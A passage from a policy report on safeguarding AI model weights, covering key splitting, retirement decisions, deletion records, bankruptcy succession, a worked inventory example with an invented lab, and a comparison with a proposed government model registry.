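and any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't, because whatever key they guess, some curve passes through it and both their points. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime, so that two shares reveal nothing at all about the key.

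Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing a share over ten years. A 3-of-3 scheme, which needs every share, would lose the key with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A 3-of-5 scheme would lose it only if at least three holders lost their shares, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

A developer could give two shares to its own staff and three to outsiders, such as a law firm, an auditor and the organisation that would take over the archive. Staff would then need at least one outsider to open the archive, and the outsiders could open it themselves if the company had closed. The company would have to trust the outsiders a good deal, although they would also need the encrypted files. When a holder leaves, the company can issue new shares of the same key, and everyone destroys the old ones.

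Splitting a key also makes deletion more convincing. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, the other two can't recover the key even if they secretly kept theirs. This fails if someone copied the whole key when three holders combined their shares earlier, so holders should combine shares rarely and on a machine that staff then erase.

RAND's highest security level rules out any alternative way to retrieve a lost key. That is sensible where theft would be catastrophic, but it makes a promise to preserve a model harder to keep. Splitting the only key is probably the best compromise, since it leaves no spare to steal.

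### The decision at retirement

When a developer announces a model's retirement, it should also set a date for deciding what happens to the weights. The end of the notice period is a natural deadline. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public ones. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks for a preview model, which is too short for this decision, so the developer should make a provisional one before launching a preview.

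The custodian first checks for court orders, regulators' orders and public promises, which may settle the matter. If they don't, the company applies a test to each option.

An organization should keep a finished model if people used it, if researchers could still learn from it, or if published results depend on it, provided the organization can protect the weights as their tier requires. Dependence on a retired model is easy to overlook. For example, someone who used a model to grade other systems might have to defend the grades years after its retirement. Because archiving is cheap and reversible, the organization should normally keep any finished model that reached the public. It should normally delete intermediate checkpoints, except for a sample spread across the training run.

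Release should be harder to justify. A developer can't decommission weights that it has released or that have leaked (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). A model should therefore qualify for release only if another model that is already downloadable is clearly more capable in every dangerous field. Outside testers should confirm this after removing the model's safeguards and training it further, since anyone who downloads it could do both. The developer may still refuse to release a model that qualifies, to protect trade secrets or because it takes the model's stated wishes seriously.

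Deletion is right when no order or promise prevents it and nobody can give a reason to keep the weights. It is also right when the company can't protect a model as well as its danger requires. In that case, researchers may first need to study it offline for a fixed period, with the deletion date set in advance.

Security, research and legal staff should decide together whether to keep a finished model and write down their reasons. If they keep it, they should review the decision after two years, or sooner if the model's tier changes. A missed review should go to a senior manager, not trigger automatic deletion, because a finished model is much harder to replace than one checkpoint among hundreds.

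### Deletion and the record that remains

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for proper disposal of data and models on decommissioning and when ownership changes, according to ISMS.online's *How a New Code of Practice Could Help Mitigate AI Risk*. The mention of ownership is useful because a company that licenses its technology and loses most of its staff, as Inflection did, may have old weights that neither it nor the licensee wants.

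To delete a model, the custodian lists every registered copy and key, including those that partners hold. Staff erase decrypted copies first and then destroy the keys. Two witnesses, at least one from outside the company, watch and check some of the drives themselves. They should also call each partner to confirm its deletion certificate.

The company should keep the entry after the weights are gone. It should record who decided to delete them and why, which copies staff erased and how, and who witnessed the erasure. It should also keep the hashes, so that investigators can recognise an exact copy if one turns up. It would also help to save the model's answers to a few thousand fixed questions, because some tests of whether one model derives from another compare only answers and could still identify a chatbot built on a stolen copy. These records take up so little space that there is no reason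 to delete them, even after the ten years for which the EU Code requires technical documentation. An outside body should hold a second copy in case the company closes.

### If the company fails

A promise to preserve weights probably wouldn't bind a bankruptcy trustee, so the developer should arrange a successor custodian while it is solvent, such as a university, a national laboratory or another developer with good security. The developer should give the successor an encrypted copy and one share of the key, under a contract that sets out when the successor may ask the other holders to combine their shares with its own. It should do this well before any bankruptcy, because a trustee can sometimes undo transfers made shortly beforehand.

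The company should also set money aside, in a trust that creditors can't easily reach, much as the EU requires of holders of strong radioactive sources. The money would mainly pay people who know the systems to find every copy after the company has stopped paying anyone else. Once a developer has less than a year's cash left, it should start deleting surplus copies, before those people leave.

### A worked example

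Suppose an invented laboratory called Larch has trained a trillion-parameter model. It has 120 checkpoints without the data needed to resume training, at 2 terabytes each, and keeps a copy of each at three sites. Two of the 120 are finished versions. An outside evaluator has an extra copy of the helpful-only model, and a cloud partner has one of the released model. Larch's own storage comes to

120 × 3 × 2 TB = 720 TB.

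AWS charges $0.00099 per gigabyte per month for its cheapest archive storage, so Larch would pay

720,000 GB × $0.00099 ≈ $713 a month,

or about $8,550 a year. Retrieving every copy once a year to check its hash would add about $1,800 at the slowest and cheapest rate. At 2 gigabytes a second, the hashing itself would take 100 hours. Labour costs far more. If the registry takes half the time of an engineer who costs $300,000 a year, that is $150,000, or more than 17 times the storage bill.

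The registry has 362 entries. At the next reconciliation, Larch's staff scan all the company's systems and ask both outside holders for an inventory with hashes.

| Place | Copies in registry | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Site 2 | 120 | 120 |
| Site 3 | 120 | 120 |
| Outside evaluator | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud partner | 1 | 1 |
| Larch's other servers | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 362 | 363 |

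The extra copy is on a server the evaluation team uses. Its hashes match checkpoint 87, and it isn't encrypted. An engineer decrypted it 14 months ago for an experiment and has since left. Larch had asked for the engineer's laptop back but hadn't asked about files on servers.

Larch cuts the server off from the network, appoints a custodian for the copy and saves the access logs before changing anything. The logs cover only the past six months and show nobody opening the file. Someone could have taken it in the eight months before that, so Larch should treat checkpoint 87 as possibly stolen. Larch then deletes the copy, sets up an alert for decrypted weights on that type of server, and asks the rest of the team about similar experiments.

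Staff have to compare the lists entry by entry, because the totals can match even when the lists differ. If a registered copy had also been missing from site 2, both totals would have been 362. Larch relies on the evaluator and the partner to report their own figures, so those figures are less reliable than the others. The partner's single entry may cover several replicas.

Larch then decides to keep 12 checkpoints, including the finished versions, and delete 108. This saves only about $640 a month, but it reduces the copies at Larch's own sites from 360 to 36. Storing those 36 for ten years costs about $8,550, the same as storing all 360 for one year. Setting aside enough to pay two engineers for six months after a bankruptcy, at the same rate as before, would add $300,000 to the fund and make up nearly all of it.

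### Government registries

Larch's registry is a company's list of its own files. By contrast, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would describe their most capable models to the government.

| | Company registry proposed here | Government registry in McKernon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Stored copies | Models, grouped into families |
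| When registration happens | At the first save | Before public deployment |
| Main contents | Location, custodian, key holders, next decision | Size, training computation and data, architecture, test results, security measures |
| Updates | Whenever a copy changes | Twice a year |
| Who can read it | A few staff and any inspector | Approved officials, though anyone could check whether a model is registered |
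| Enforcement | The company's own rules | Business customers may use only registered models, with fines for developers |

McKernon and colleagues cite the NRC's registry of products containing nuclear material as a precedent. That registry, which their proposal resembles, describes the design, safety and permitted uses of each type of product. The NRC tracks individual sources in a separate National Source Tracking System, and a registry of weights is more like that system.

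Such a government registry would therefore miss most dormant weights. Companies never deploy intermediate checkpoints and usually don't deploy helpful-only variants. Developers would also have to maintain information on only the most capable models in each family, so older ones would gradually drop out. These limits are reasonable for a system meant to inform policy at little cost, but they exclude the copies that companies are most likely to forget.

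Among the existing schemes that the 2024 report surveys, President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt most directly with weights. It required developers of the largest models to report who owned the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China's algorithm registry, begun in 2021, records basic details such as the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment.

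A government registry could cover retired models by adding a few fields. It could record whether each model is in service, archived or deleted, who its custodian and successor are, and when the developer last reconciled its copies. If a developer went bankrupt, officials would know whom to call and which models to ask about, without needing the location of any file. New York's new AI office may already be able to ask for this information.

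### Objections to keeping a registry

A registry is useful to thieves because it lists the most valuable weights, where they are and who looks after them. McKernon and colleagues accept that the location of hardware and the names of people with access could help someone plan sabotage or theft, and they recommend strict confidentiality. A company can reduce the danger by keeping locations in a separate system from model descriptions, showing each custodian only their own entries, and logging every search. It could also add a few false entries that lead to worthless files and set off an alarm when anyone opens them. RAND recommends similar decoys from its third security level upwards.

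The objection has some force for the handful of copies in tier A, whose locations might be better kept on a system with no network connection. It seems weak for the rest, because an intruder who could read the registry could probably also list the files in storage. Without a registry, the company would also have trouble working out what the intruder had taken.

Researchers may object to central storage and limits on copying, which will slow them down, though automatic registration shouldn't. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how far to restrict access. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data work and whether they seriously harm legitimate research. Since these are informed opinions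 rather than measurements, a company should try the controls on one team and record the delays. People will make private copies to avoid rules that are too burdensome, which is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only to tier A.

Companies also worry that outside inspectors will learn their secrets. Inspectors don't need to read any weights, since hashes are enough to match files to registry entries, but a full registry still reveals how many models a company has trained, how large they are and when it trained them. That information would be useful to a competitor. To limit what leaves the company, the inspector could work at its offices and take away only a short report.

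Inspectors can also check a sample. If 10% of the entries in a large registry are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains at least one wrong entry is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

However, a sample of entries can't reveal a copy that has no entry. To look for such copies, the inspector has to choose servers at random and watch staff scan them. This is more intrusive, but it is the only one of these checks that could have found the extra copy of checkpoint 87.
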